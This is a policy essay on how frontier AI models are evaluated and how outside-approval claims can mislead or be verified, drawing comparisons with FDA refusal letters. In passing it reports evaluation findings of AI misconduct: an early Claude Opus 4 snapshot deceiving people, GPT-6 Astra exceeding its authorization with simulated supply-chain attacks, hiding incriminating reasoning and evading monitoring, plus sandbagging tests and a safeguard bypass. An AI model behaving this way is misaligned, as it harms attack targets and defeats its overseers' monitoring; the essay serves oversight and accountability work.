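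The Trump administration chose self-policing. On 29 September 2026 the President and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

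There is a decent case for such an accord. Six companies signed at once, including Meta, which had stayed out of the European code, while a law might have taken years. Methods for testing AI are also still immature, so a law that required today's tests could force companies to spend money on the wrong ones. The signatories can change an accord as soon as they agree to.

But if an accord can't be enforced, the company that most needs it can ignore a bad report or replace the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues fear that endorsing this approach will undermine independent verification in general. That seems right if companies start calling any auditor they hire under the accord independent. The accord could still be a useful first step if the companies publish who audited them and on what terms.

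### How a pooled fund would work

The developer picks the evaluator under nearly all of these rules. A pooled fund would end that. Kalkar and colleagues describe a detailed version, which would work roughly like this:

1. A law makes AI companies pay a fee in advance. The amount depends on how many models a company is likely to need evaluated and how complicated the work will be.
2. An administrator collects the money. Neither the companies nor the evaluators help to govern the fund, a public body approves its budget, and an outside auditor checks its accounts each year.
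3. Approved evaluators bid for a job by submitting a plan. The plan names the version of the model, the question, the methods and the evidence that the evaluator will need.
4. A committee rules out bidders with weak methods or poor security before it compares prices. If several good bidders remain, it rotates the work among them or holds a competition.
5. The evaluator does the work, and the administrator pays at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the final assessment. The administrator does not see the findings, so it cannot reward or punish the evaluator for them.
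6. The company and the body that approves evaluators receive the full report. If the company disputes a technical finding, a panel of other evaluators reviews it. The money for this comes from a reserve, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto its use.
7. A regulator or court decides what the findings mean for the model.

Under this plan a developer could still dispute a strict report, but it could not keep trying evaluators until one gave it a pass.

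Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company pay the fund 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would be about $10 million to $50 million for each of the leading companies in 2025, so one large company's contribution could exceed CAISI's whole budget. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would provide the first money, and the fund would move assessors to a different company after a set period. A voluntary fund could start sooner than a compulsory one, but companies could stop contributing if they disliked the results.

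Bidding may be too slow for an industry that releases models about every two months. If so, the fund could instead assign each company an evaluator for a few years. A greater difficulty is that the committee can rotate work only if several evaluators can do it, and there may be only one for a specialised question in biology.

Companies would still provide the money, and would presumably lobby over the fund's fees and rules, as drug companies do over the FDA's. Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any payment model because so little evidence shows which works. They see promise in letting insurers pay, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. That works well for ordinary losses, but an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, and an AI catastrophe might do far more damage than any policy would cover. The Gujarat trial supports a central pool only in combination with random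 assignment and repeat checks, so a fund without repeat checks might work less well than hoped.

The table compares the fund with the main rules.

| Rule or proposal | Must developers take part? | Who approves the evaluator? | Who picks the evaluator? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | No | A state agency | Developer | Developer only |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No named authority | Developer, by default | Developer; the law requires an audit, not clearance |
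| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, above a certain size | Under Secretary of Commerce, for IVOs | Developer | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| EU code of practice | Only if they sign | No licensing body | Developer | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| White House accord | No | No licensing body | Developer | Developer only |
| Pooled fund (proposal) | Yes, if a law creates it | A separate oversight body | The fund's committee | A regulator or court, if the law gives it the power |

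### Should the government clear each model?

Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, wants a compulsory review before release and says that a model that fails should not reach the public. Either CAISI or licensed IVOs could do the reviewing. The argument for CAISI is that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and that a government body can use classified intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks that private evaluators cannot easily see. CAISI also does not depend on developers for contracts.

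Government officials have already acted as the gatekeeper for a model. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access worldwide. Sexton says that the directive came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and called officials, and that no systematic evaluation had shown Fable 5 to be more dangerous than its rivals. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe.

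This strengthens Sexton's case in one way, because if the White House can already suspend a model, a regular procedure with published reasons would be fairer than a phone call. But it also weakens the case, because it suggests that a president with a permanent power over every release could delay a model from a company he disliked or rush through one from a company he favoured.

The FRONTIER Act tries to limit the danger by requiring the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, and by letting the developer get a hearing and then go to court. It would also bar all officials, including the President, from using any other route to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. These are real safeguards, but a president could still dismiss a Secretary who refused to act, or find different grounds for a restriction.

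An earlier proposal from the same two representatives, the Great American AI Act, relied more on judges. Under the June discussion draft, an IVO would report an imminent threat to the US Attorney General and to the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court for an injunction, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. A judge is harder for a president to influence, but going to court takes time, and a model can do a great deal of harm before a court rules.

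Delay is the other common objection to requiring government clearance. Sexton concedes that agencies like the FDA can take years, while AI developers release models every few months. A deadline would help, but someone has to decide what happens when the agency misses it. If the model may then go on sale, an understaffed agency will let models through by running out of time. If the model must keep waiting, the agency can block it without giving a reason. Allowing the sale seems more acceptable for models only slightly more capable than those already on sale, and making the developer wait seems more acceptable for a model that can do something new and dangerous. Either way, CAISI would need far more people, and Sexton asks for at least $100 million a year.

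Anthropic's position lies between mandatory clearance before release and the present system. In its June 2026 framework, it argued for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. It also said that the government should be able to block or deter a model's release if an outside assessment finds an unacceptable risk. The advantage is that evaluators would establish the facts, and officials who answer to voters would decide how much risk the public should bear. Officials would also need evidence from an assessment before acting, which would have ruled out something like the Fable 5 directive.

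How often the government could act depends on what counts as unacceptable. By October Anthropic was offering lawmakers a draft bill under which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk" on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that helped thousands of criminals commit smaller frauds could be very harmful without reaching that threshold. A narrow threshold protects developers from political interference, but most bad findings would lead to no government action.

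### Private verifiers and the shortage of experts

Fathom argues that government cannot keep pace with the technology and that companies should not evaluate their own systems. It proposes that the government define what is safe enough and license private organizations to check whether AI systems meet that definition. Private firms can pay more than the civil service and change their methods without waiting for new regulations. Competition among them might also produce better tests, and no single politician could influence them all.

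Competition among verifiers is a problem as well as an advantage, because the developer is the customer. Fathom, the idea's main promoter, would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser harms, and it acknowledges that a competitive market fits the voluntary part more naturally. A hospital buying an AI system will probably prefer one approved by a demanding verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be demanding. But a developer that must be verified to stay in business has a reason to prefer the easiest verifier.

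OpenAI would give developers the most freedom. Under its 2026 blueprint, as Fathom describes it, developers would hire their own outside auditor, CAISI would set the method for audits without defining what is safe enough, and the government would have an advisory role. This arrangement could begin almost immediately. A developer knows which evaluator has the right skills for a particular model, and is likely to share more with people it chose and trusts. OpenAI has also stressed that a model's abilities depend on the tools and memory around it, so an evaluator without the developer's full cooperation may test the wrong thing.

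The blueprint is nonetheless the most exposed to developers shopping for lenient evaluators. A common method would stop the crudest forms of this, because auditors could not leave out compulsory tests, but a developer could still choose the auditor who interprets ambiguous results most leniently. If developers continue to choose their auditors, they should at least have to disclose every auditor they approached or dismissed and every result they received.

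A shortage of experts would limit all of these plans. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised groups and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had roughly 21 to 50, Apollo about 15 to 20, and UK AISI more than 100 technical staff. A government gate and IVOs would compete for the same people, both with each other and with AI companies. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by delaying the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary has licensed one with the capacity to take on work. Congress's auditors would then report every year on whether the market was growing and whether the IVOs were independent of the industry.

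The shortage of experts is a good reason to start with the few most capable models, but a weaker reason to let developers choose their evaluators, since assigning an evaluator takes no more experts than hiring one. Congress could keep most of the FRONTIER Act, including the licences, the reports to government and the power to suspend, but have a pooled fund assign the IVO. It could also require developers to wait a few weeks before releasing a model with dangerous new abilities, so that the IVO could examine the final version first. This would not amount to clearance unless someone had to approve the release, but the Secretary would have the IVO's findings before the model reached the public.

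## What a claim of outside approval says and leaves out

A developer that chooses its own evaluator usually also writes the first public account of what the evaluator found. Drug companies do the same when the FDA rejects a drug, and football clubs do it when a player goes back into a game. A true account can mislead readers as much as a false one if it leaves out what they most need to know.

### The parts of an approval claim

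Suppose an AI developer announces that "independent experts tested our model before release". To know what this is worth, a reader needs seven facts:

1. Who evaluated the model, and who chose and paid them.
2. Which version they examined, and whether its safeguards were on.
3. Which questions they tried to answer.
4. What access they had, including time, records and staff.
5. What they found.
6. What they recommended, if anything.
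7. Whether they could have refused the release.

The announcement covers only part of the first item. It would be true whether the experts spent four months with the final version and found nothing wrong, or spent two days with an early copy and then advised the developer to scrap it.

The fifth item means little without the third and fourth. An evaluator who finds no faults in one afternoon provides weaker evidence than one who finds two small faults in a month, although the first result sounds better.

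A claim of outside approval can also mix the evaluator's findings with the developer's conclusions. Many evaluators report measurements without making recommendations. For example, an evaluator might report that a model solved a third of its hacking problems, and the developer might add that the risk is acceptable. A press release can easily put both in one sentence, making it look as if the evaluator had also judged the risk acceptable.

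### How a true statement can mislead

Outside testing doesn't imply approval, though readers often assume it does. The security company Irregular tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could hack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher score here means a more dangerous ability, so a reader who was reassured because a security company had tested the model would be misreading the result.

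A claim that an outside expert "cleared" something may describe only a consultation, as it did when Miami's coach credited a neurologist with clearing Tua Tagovailoa. Drug companies consult the FDA long before they apply for approval, and some then ignore its advice. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, studied 103 letters in which the agency refused to begin a full review because the application was incomplete. In 27 of them, the FDA pointed to earlier advice or concerns that the company had not addressed, so each of those companies could truthfully have said that it had consulted the FDA.

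A claim can also make one finding seem to cover the whole product. If biologists test only whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, calling the model "safety tested" suggests that they also looked at hacking, fraud and the model's effect on lonely teenagers. This is hard to notice because the phrase is literally true.

Omitting an unfavourable finding is worse, because even a careful reader cannot know that the finding exists. Only someone who has seen both the findings and the public statements can measure how often this happens.

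Finally, a developer may leave the evaluator unnamed. In the overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it knows that Astra resists jailbreaks partly from "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing", but names no external tester. It later names Gray Swan, but for a different test, which checked whether malicious instructions hidden in outside content could hijack the model. OpenAI doesn't explain the omission in the overview. The likely reason is brevity, though a name takes up little room. Without a name, a reader can't ask the evaluator anything or find out who paid for the work.

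### What drug companies said about 61 refusals

For years the FDA kept most of its complete response letters confidential while a drug remained unapproved, so the public learned why the drug had been turned down mainly from its maker. FDA staff could read both the letters and the companies' announcements. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues compared the two in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (BMJ, 2015).

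The researchers took all 61 applications for drugs with new active ingredients that first received a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They searched company websites, the wider internet and company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for press releases about the letters. Each letter and press release was split into separate statements, which were sorted into seven broad subjects and 64 narrower ones. The researchers counted a match whenever a press release covered the same issue as the letter.

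| What the FDA told the company | How often a press release disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Any statement in a letter | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| A statement about effectiveness | 30 of 191 (16%) |
| A statement about safety | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| A call for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 19 of 32 letters (59%) |
| A higher death rate among treated participants | 1 of 7 letters |

Companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and another 13 press releases matched nothing in the letter. For 24 of the 61 drugs, the public could not have learned any of the FDA's reasons from a press release. The FDA cited safety or effectiveness problems in 87% of the letters, and cited both in 29 of them.

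Peter Lurie, who led the study, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the statements companies did make were "typically accurate". But he also said that only a minority of the press releases made clear that the company could not start selling the drug, according to The Rheumatologist. A company might truthfully write that it had received a letter from the FDA and looked forward to working with the agency, and a patient might not realise that the FDA had declined to approve the drug.

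In six of the seven cases where treated participants had a higher death rate, the press release gave neither the figure nor an explanation. This omission is the most troubling result, although a higher death rate doesn't prove that the drug killed anyone. It can arise by chance, particularly in a small trial, and some of the companies may have had a good explanation.

Karst and Torrente, two lawyers who write about the FDA, thought the study's figures were largely uninformative (*Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, 2015). Their best objection was that nobody had established how many of the 687 statements were material, which roughly means that they would matter to a reasonable investor. The letters averaged about 11 statements each, and some of those must have been minor. Lurie and colleagues did not expect a press release to cover everything. Some companies also told investors more in their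 SEC filings. Of 33 letters mentioned in both a press release and a filing, seven were described in more detail in the filing.

This is a fair objection to the 14% figure, which gives a labelling query the same weight as a fatal side effect. It applies much less to the other results. A new clinical trial can take years and cost many millions of dollars, and companies failed to mention 13 of the 32 requests for one.

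Karst and Torrente also called the study advocacy by "a hardly unbiased agency", since the FDA wanted to be able to publish its letters. The authors did have that interest, and because they concealed which drugs they had studied, outsiders could not easily recheck their work. But Karst and Torrente were not neutral either, since they ended by urging companies not to give in to pressure for disclosure.

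The sample was also too small to show what kind of company discloses more. Pink Sheet (2015) reproduced figures from the study that suggest companies disclosed at least one reason for 68% of the drugs that the FDA later approved and 56% of the rest, but this gap could easily be due to chance.

Chahal and colleagues' later study provides some evidence on materiality. Companies disclosed only 16 of the 103 letters refusing to begin a review, and 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave (5%), even counting partial mentions. Companies whose shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35. Small companies gave at least one reason for 10 of their 51 letters, and large companies did so for one of 51.

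This pattern suggests that companies speak up mainly when investors would care, because one failed application can ruin a small company but hardly affects a large one. Karst and Torrente were probably right that materiality explains much of the silence. But it is a poor excuse from a patient's point of view, because someone waiting for a drug has the same interest in its safety problems whether it comes from a small company or a large one.

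Later accounts misstated some of the study's results. When the FDA began publishing batches of letters in July 2025, it said that companies had avoided mentioning 85% of its concerns about safety and effectiveness. This matches the table, which shows that companies disclosed 52 of 341 such statements. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reported instead that 85% of *companies* had not mentioned such concerns, which is a different and much worse accusation. The FDA also went somewhat beyond the study when it wrote that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons, because the study had mostly counted omissions. A serious enough omission can misrepresent a decision, but the study did not measure how often that happened.

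More recent letters show the same problem. PharmaVoice reported discrepancies between what Corcept Therapeutics told investors about the rejection of its drug for Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder, and what the FDA had said.

### Registered, cleared, authorized and approved

Medical products at least have an official vocabulary for outside approval. US law and the FDA give different meanings to four words that sound similar in an advertisement.

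| Term | Typical product | What the FDA has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | A factory | Nothing about the product; the owner has told the FDA that the factory exists |
| Cleared | A medical device of moderate risk | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
| Authorized | A vaccine, drug or test in an emergency | The product may be effective, and its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks |
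| Approved | A new drug, or a high-risk device such as a heart valve | The company has shown that the product is safe and effective enough for a stated use |

In practice, "FDA registered" is the most misleading of these claims. A bottle of vitamins may carry the words "made in an FDA-registered facility", but the FDA does not approve dietary supplements before they go on sale, and a company can register a factory without proving anything about its products. Federal rules for medical devices treat as misleading any suggestion that registration means official approval.

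A device maker needs the FDA's permission before it can advertise a product as "cleared", but the FDA mainly checks how the device compares with an older one, often without requiring a clinical trial. If the older device was mediocre, an equivalent one may be mediocre too.

Emergency authorization requires less evidence than approval because delay could cause deaths. Americans received the first COVID-19 vaccines under such authorizations in December 2020, and the FDA approved the first of them in August 2021, after reviewing more data. The agency also uses "authorized" in other settings. It authorizes some devices that have no older equivalent, and it authorizes the sale of certain tobacco products without regarding them as safe.

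Even "approved" applies only to a particular use. Doctors in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and a clinic that does so can truthfully advertise an "FDA-approved drug", though the FDA may never have judged whether the drug works for those conditions.

AI developers have no comparable official terms for a model that is ready for release. A developer can describe a model as evaluated, validated or "red-teamed" (attacked by testers looking for faults) and decide for itself how much work each word requires. A reader who wants more detail has to read the system card.

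### What AI developers credit to outsiders

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 includes Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early snapshot, a rare case of a developer publishing an outsider's disapproval. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes the company as saying that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had seen in the snapshot. This agreement makes the findings more credible, since the two groups have different interests. It also makes it a little more plausible that Anthropic could tell, without asking Apollo again, whether it had fixed the problem.

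Apollo based its advice on how often the snapshot deceived people in situations where deception would help it reach a goal. Someone hostile to Anthropic could exaggerate this finding by writing "Experts say Claude is too deceptive to release," which leaves out both the situations and the version tested. Anthropic could have misled readers just as badly by hiding the finding behind the phrase "externally tested."

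Anthropic's disclosure brought it unwelcome news coverage. Fortune's article about it also noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for late or missing model cards. A developer that publishes no card may face a complaint about transparency, but publishing a full card gives critics something to quote. Readers who want more such disclosures should probably judge a developer that admits a problem less harshly than one that publishes nothing.

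Most cards mix outside tests with the developer's own, so it makes sense to check each conclusion separately. OpenAI names the testers for each section in the contents list of its GPT-5.5 card. Anthropic cites outsiders in the summaries of its 2026 cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Subject or conclusion | Outside evidence cited in the contents list or summary |
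|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking ability | Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test | Apollo |
| GPT-5.5 | Ability to improve AI systems | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Well below Anthropic's engineers at AI research | METR's tests, "consistent with this conclusion" |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Low risk of the model acting against people's intentions | None |
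| Claude Opus 5 | Hacking ability | UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not able to help create novel chemical or biological weapons | None |

Outside evaluators appear most often in hacking tests, where they can score a model on whether it solved a problem. They appear less often in the broad judgments that a risk is low, which matter more to the decision to release. Developers may well have good evidence of their own for those judgments. But for Opus 5, "evaluated by UK AISI" refers to hacking tests, so it doesn't show that outsiders checked the risk from biological weapons.

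The phrase "consistent with" can also describe weak evidence. If a bathroom scale can show only "under 100 kilos", its reading is consistent with a man's claim that he weighs 60, but he would get the same reading if he weighed 90. METR's tests strongly support Anthropic's conclusion only if they would probably have come out differently had Mythos 5 been as good as a human engineer. A developer could settle this in one sentence by describing the result that would have contradicted its conclusion.

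### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within what its user had authorized. The evidence in the card's overview came from OpenAI itself. It included a new set of tests and a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also said that Sol had gone beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

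UK AISI published its own findings on 28 September, reporting that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters meant to catch dangerous hacking) switched off.

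The two sets of figures can both be correct, because OpenAI and UK AISI gave the models different tasks, and a model that never oversteps in one kind of situation may often overstep in another. The 0% figure supports a claim about OpenAI's test, but not the general claim that Astra keeps to its limits better than Sol, because Astra did worse in UK AISI's simulations.

OpenAI's claim was about Astra's own tendencies, which are easier to observe with the filters off. OpenAI could point out that the public only gets Astra with the filters on, but it would have a better defence if it changed anything relevant between the pre-release version and the final one.

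Socket, a security company, notes that OpenAI described independent evaluations with similar findings in the system card but left them out of its launch announcement. The evaluations are also missing from the seven points of the card's overview, much of which OpenAI published separately as *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Presumably, far more people read the announcement or the overview than the body of the very long card, so most readers would have seen only the favourable comparison.

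OpenAI did disclose in the overview that Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers instructed it to. The company was therefore willing to report other unfavourable results, which makes the gap harder to explain as simple concealment. It may have thought the outside simulations too artificial for a summary, but one more sentence could have let readers judge that for themselves.

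OpenAI has also changed the card since its release. On 9 September it added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and on 22 September it corrected some of Astra's scores on health questions. These are improvements, but anyone who quotes the card needs to give a date, because a journalist who wrote about the alignment tests on launch day did not have the fuller warning.

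### What can a developer leave out?

Companies have reasonable grounds for leaving things out. A press release that repeated 11 concerns from a regulator would be hard to read, and few customers want every test in a system card. Karst and Torrente argued that rivals, who already monitor the drug studies that companies list on a public register, would use published refusal letters to gain an advantage. AI developers also have to worry about attackers, who could follow a detailed account of how a tester defeated a safeguard. Contracts between developers and evaluators may limit publication too.

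These arguments justify leaving out details more often than results. A developer can keep the test questions, the successful attack and the model's design secret and still report that a tester got past the safeguards. The FDA did something similar in July 2025, when it published more than 200 letters after removing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The example is imperfect because the agency had already approved the drugs in that first batch, and a company with a pending application has more to lose from disclosure. But it shows that a regulator can often explain a refusal without revealing how to make the product.

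A practical test for an omission is whether the missing fact would change what a sensible reader does or believes. Readers nearly always need to know if the evaluator saw a different version, advised against release or looked at only one danger, but they seldom need the name of a software tool. Under this test, a press release should include the FDA's statement that a drug needs another trial, but it usually doesn't need to mention a request to reword the label.

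In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that, under a central part of the main securities anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over half-truths (statements that mislead because of what they omit) but not over pure silence. A company that discusses a refusal therefore has more to explain than one that says nothing. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), written by a law firm for drug companies, warns that readers may now compare a company's account of a refusal with the FDA's own words. But silence is a poor model for medicine or AI, because people other than investors depend on the product.

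Brevity is the weaker of the two excuses, because a fair claim can be quite short. An AI developer could write, for example:

> We chose and paid a biosecurity firm, named in our system card, to test a near-final version for ten days, with safeguards on and off. It found two weaknesses, which we fixed and retested ourselves. It examined no risks outside biosecurity, made no recommendation and could not have stopped the release.

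That takes about 50 words, covers all seven parts, and puts the evaluator's name one click away. It reveals nothing that would help a competitor or an attacker.

An evaluator may have a good reason to stay anonymous, such as classified work or a fear of harassment. The developer can still explain why the name is missing, what kind of organization the evaluator was, who paid it and whether it was free to publish. Readers should give the result less weight even so, because they have only the developer's word that the evaluator exists and is competent.

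Confidentiality is most defensible when an evaluator finds a dangerous weakness that the developer hasn't yet fixed, because even a vague public warning might tell attackers where to look. The developer could reasonably wait to disclose the finding, provided that it doesn't advertise the evaluation as a success in the meantime. If it mentions the evaluation, it should say that it is withholding a security finding and give a date by which it will publish more. If even that would be unsafe, it can leave the evaluator out of its publicity until it has fixed the weakness.

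## How a claim of outside approval can be verified

A developer could cover all seven parts of an approval claim and still have made some of them up. To check the claim, a reader needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. The table ranks five sources of evidence, starting with the one that relies most on the developer.

| Source | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's word | Contradictions with the company's own earlier statements | Almost any careful falsehood or omission |
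| A named evaluator's confirmation | An evaluation that never happened | Findings that the company left out or exaggerated |
| The evaluator's own full report | A different version, a narrower question or an unfavourable finding | Evidence that the evaluator never saw or could not publish |
| A public register kept by the gatekeeper | A clearance that does not exist, or that covers a different use | Weak or false evidence behind a genuine clearance |
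| A later inquiry with power to obtain records | Private warnings and suppressed findings | Anything nobody wrote down or kept |

The ranking reflects how much each check relies on the company, not how much a reader learns from it. A register entry may show only that a product has permission, while an evaluator's report can run to dozens of pages. An inquiry can reveal the most, but it usually starts after something has gone wrong, and the public may never see the evidence, as with the joint football review of Tua Tagovailoa's return.

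A claim of outside approval that gives no details is still useful if it names the evaluator. On its page of voluntary commitments, Anthropic states that it has worked with UK AISI, CAISI and METR on testing its models. The statement doesn't specify a model, version or finding, but readers know whom to ask. If METR confirms that it tested an Anthropic model, that shows the evaluation took place but little else, since METR's findings could have been unfavorable.

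### Looking up a drug

The FDA's registers make claims of approval fairly easy to check. Its main drug database, Drugs@FDA, covers most drugs approved since 1939, and for most of those approved since 1998 it includes documents such as the approval letter, the label and the staff's reviews. Someone who sees a drug advertised as "FDA-approved for migraine" can check whether the label lists migraine as a use. Cleared medical devices are in a separate database, where each has a number beginning with K and usually a summary that names the older device it resembles.

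The FDA writes these entries, so a company cannot add a false approval or delete a warning. But an entry does not prove that the review behind it was sound. If a company faked its trial data and the reviewers did not notice, the drug would appear in the database like any other.

Until 2025 the registers were much less useful for checking refusals. That July the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, all for drugs it had since approved. The FDA described them as responses to applications from 2020 to 2024, and it has since added letters going back to 2002. The letters are useful to historians and to companies that want to avoid others' mistakes, but they came too late to help anyone judge a company's account of a recent refusal.

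On 4 September 2025 the agency also posted 89 letters about drugs it had not approved, including some whose makers had withdrawn their applications. *(Update) FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics* (Jungman, 2025) explains that the agency promised to publish new refusals promptly, with the company's name. This lets people check a company's account of a refusal against the letter itself. If a company announces on Monday that the FDA had some questions about manufacturing, and on Friday the FDA posts a letter asking for another trial, anyone can compare the two.

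### Have companies become more candid?

Publishing the FDA's refusal letters has probably made drug companies more candid about them, but the evidence is thin. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that analysts who follow drug companies think the companies' announcements have become more detailed. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, recalled a company that, when refusals were still private, kept saying it needed more clarity about what the FDA wanted. She later obtained the letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, which showed that the FDA had been clear all along.

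Disc Medicine is the best example of the new candour. When the FDA refused its drug bitopertin in February 2026, Disc published the refusal letter alongside its own announcement. Its chief executive said the company was proud to be part of a new standard. Disc presumably expected the FDA to publish the letter anyway, so it is hard to know how much credit the company deserves. This hardly matters for checking claims, since the policy works even if companies are candid only because they expect readers to find out.

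Baral had not seen a formal quantitative study of the policy's effect, and her view that companies disclose more was a personal impression. Someone could repeat Lurie and colleagues' comparison using letters sent after September 2025. If companies had disclosed, say, 90% of the requests for new trials, up from 59%, that would be strong evidence of a change, although their habits may also have shifted for other reasons since 2013.

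Companies may also adapt in less helpful ways. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, expects them to write their applications differently, and the FDA to write its letters differently, now that both know the letters will become public. An official who worries about headlines might write a vaguer letter, which would help neither the company nor the public. Publication also appears to have paused by November 2026, which shows that prompt publication depends on the agency's continued interest, even after it has made a promise.

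### The confidentiality objection

Jungman, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, raises two objections to publishing refusal letters. First, a letter may reveal a company's technology or its plans for future trials, even after redaction. When she wrote, she knew of no company that the FDA had asked to confirm that all its secrets had been removed. Second, an FDA regulation, 21 CFR 314.430, restricts what the agency may disclose about an application before approval, including whether the application exists. Jungman and her colleagues found about two dozen cases in which the September letters seemed to be the first public sign that a company had applied.

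The FDA could answer the objection about secrets by giving a company a few days to propose redactions and then deciding itself what to redact. Drug companies disagreed about the danger when the FDA considered publishing refusals in 2010. Bausch + Lomb warned that publication could expose details of trial design and jeopardise innovative research, while GSK supported it provided that the agency protected information that would truly help competitors.

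The objection about unannounced applications is stronger. A company that has never mentioned its application has made no approval claim, so the public has nothing to verify. The FDA could keep those applications confidential and publish the letter once the company has spoken about the review. But patients and doctors might want to know about a safety problem even if the company had never advertised the drug.

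Publishing the letters also leaves much of the record private. The minutes of meetings between companies and the FDA would show what the agency advised before a company applied, and Baral says companies are "completely loath" to release them. A company could still claim that a refusal came as a surprise even if the FDA had been warning it for years, unless the letter mentioned the warnings.

### What AI has instead of a register

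No public authority keeps a comparable register of AI models, mainly because none routinely clears them. Evaluators' own websites are the nearest substitute. METR lists its publications by date, including summaries of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 that September, so readers can quickly find its account of either test.

A missing entry is harder to interpret. METR may not have tested the model, may still be writing its report, or may have tested it under terms that did not allow publication. The FDA's approval database doesn't have this ambiguity, because a new drug cannot normally go on sale without an approval.

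The report also has to identify the exact version of the model. A product name like "Claude Opus 4" is not enough, since Apollo tested an early snapshot and customers got a different version. A dated version number is better, and a cryptographic hash would be better still. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters a single number in them. If the evaluator and the developer published the same hash, readers would know that both meant the same files. Readers would still have to trust that the developer was running those files, and the hash would not cover filters or instructions that the developer had added around the model.

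Developers' own reports could be easier to check too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting evaluations of dangerous abilities, starting with chemistry and biology. It aims to let the public see what an evaluation tests, how the testers ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions. A standard like this makes omissions easier to notice, because readers can check a report against a list, but it can't show that what the developer wrote is true.

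### Reading around the redactions

Redactions do less harm if the evaluator can describe them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. It begins with a statement that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. A reader who trusts METR can then treat the published evidence as a fair selection.

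Anthropic said it would show the text redacted from its Opus 4.6 sabotage report to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. METR notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it received the unredacted report. Outside review helps with the main worry about redactions, which is that they hide something embarrassing rather than something dangerous.

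Readers can only partly check METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7 times, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it had included unreleased models. Readers can compare the two figures and see a plausible reason for the gap, but they can't redo METR's calculation because they don't have most of the best evidence.

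Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Until a second evaluator sees the same material, outsiders can't say much about whether METR read it correctly.

### How much did the auditor take on trust?

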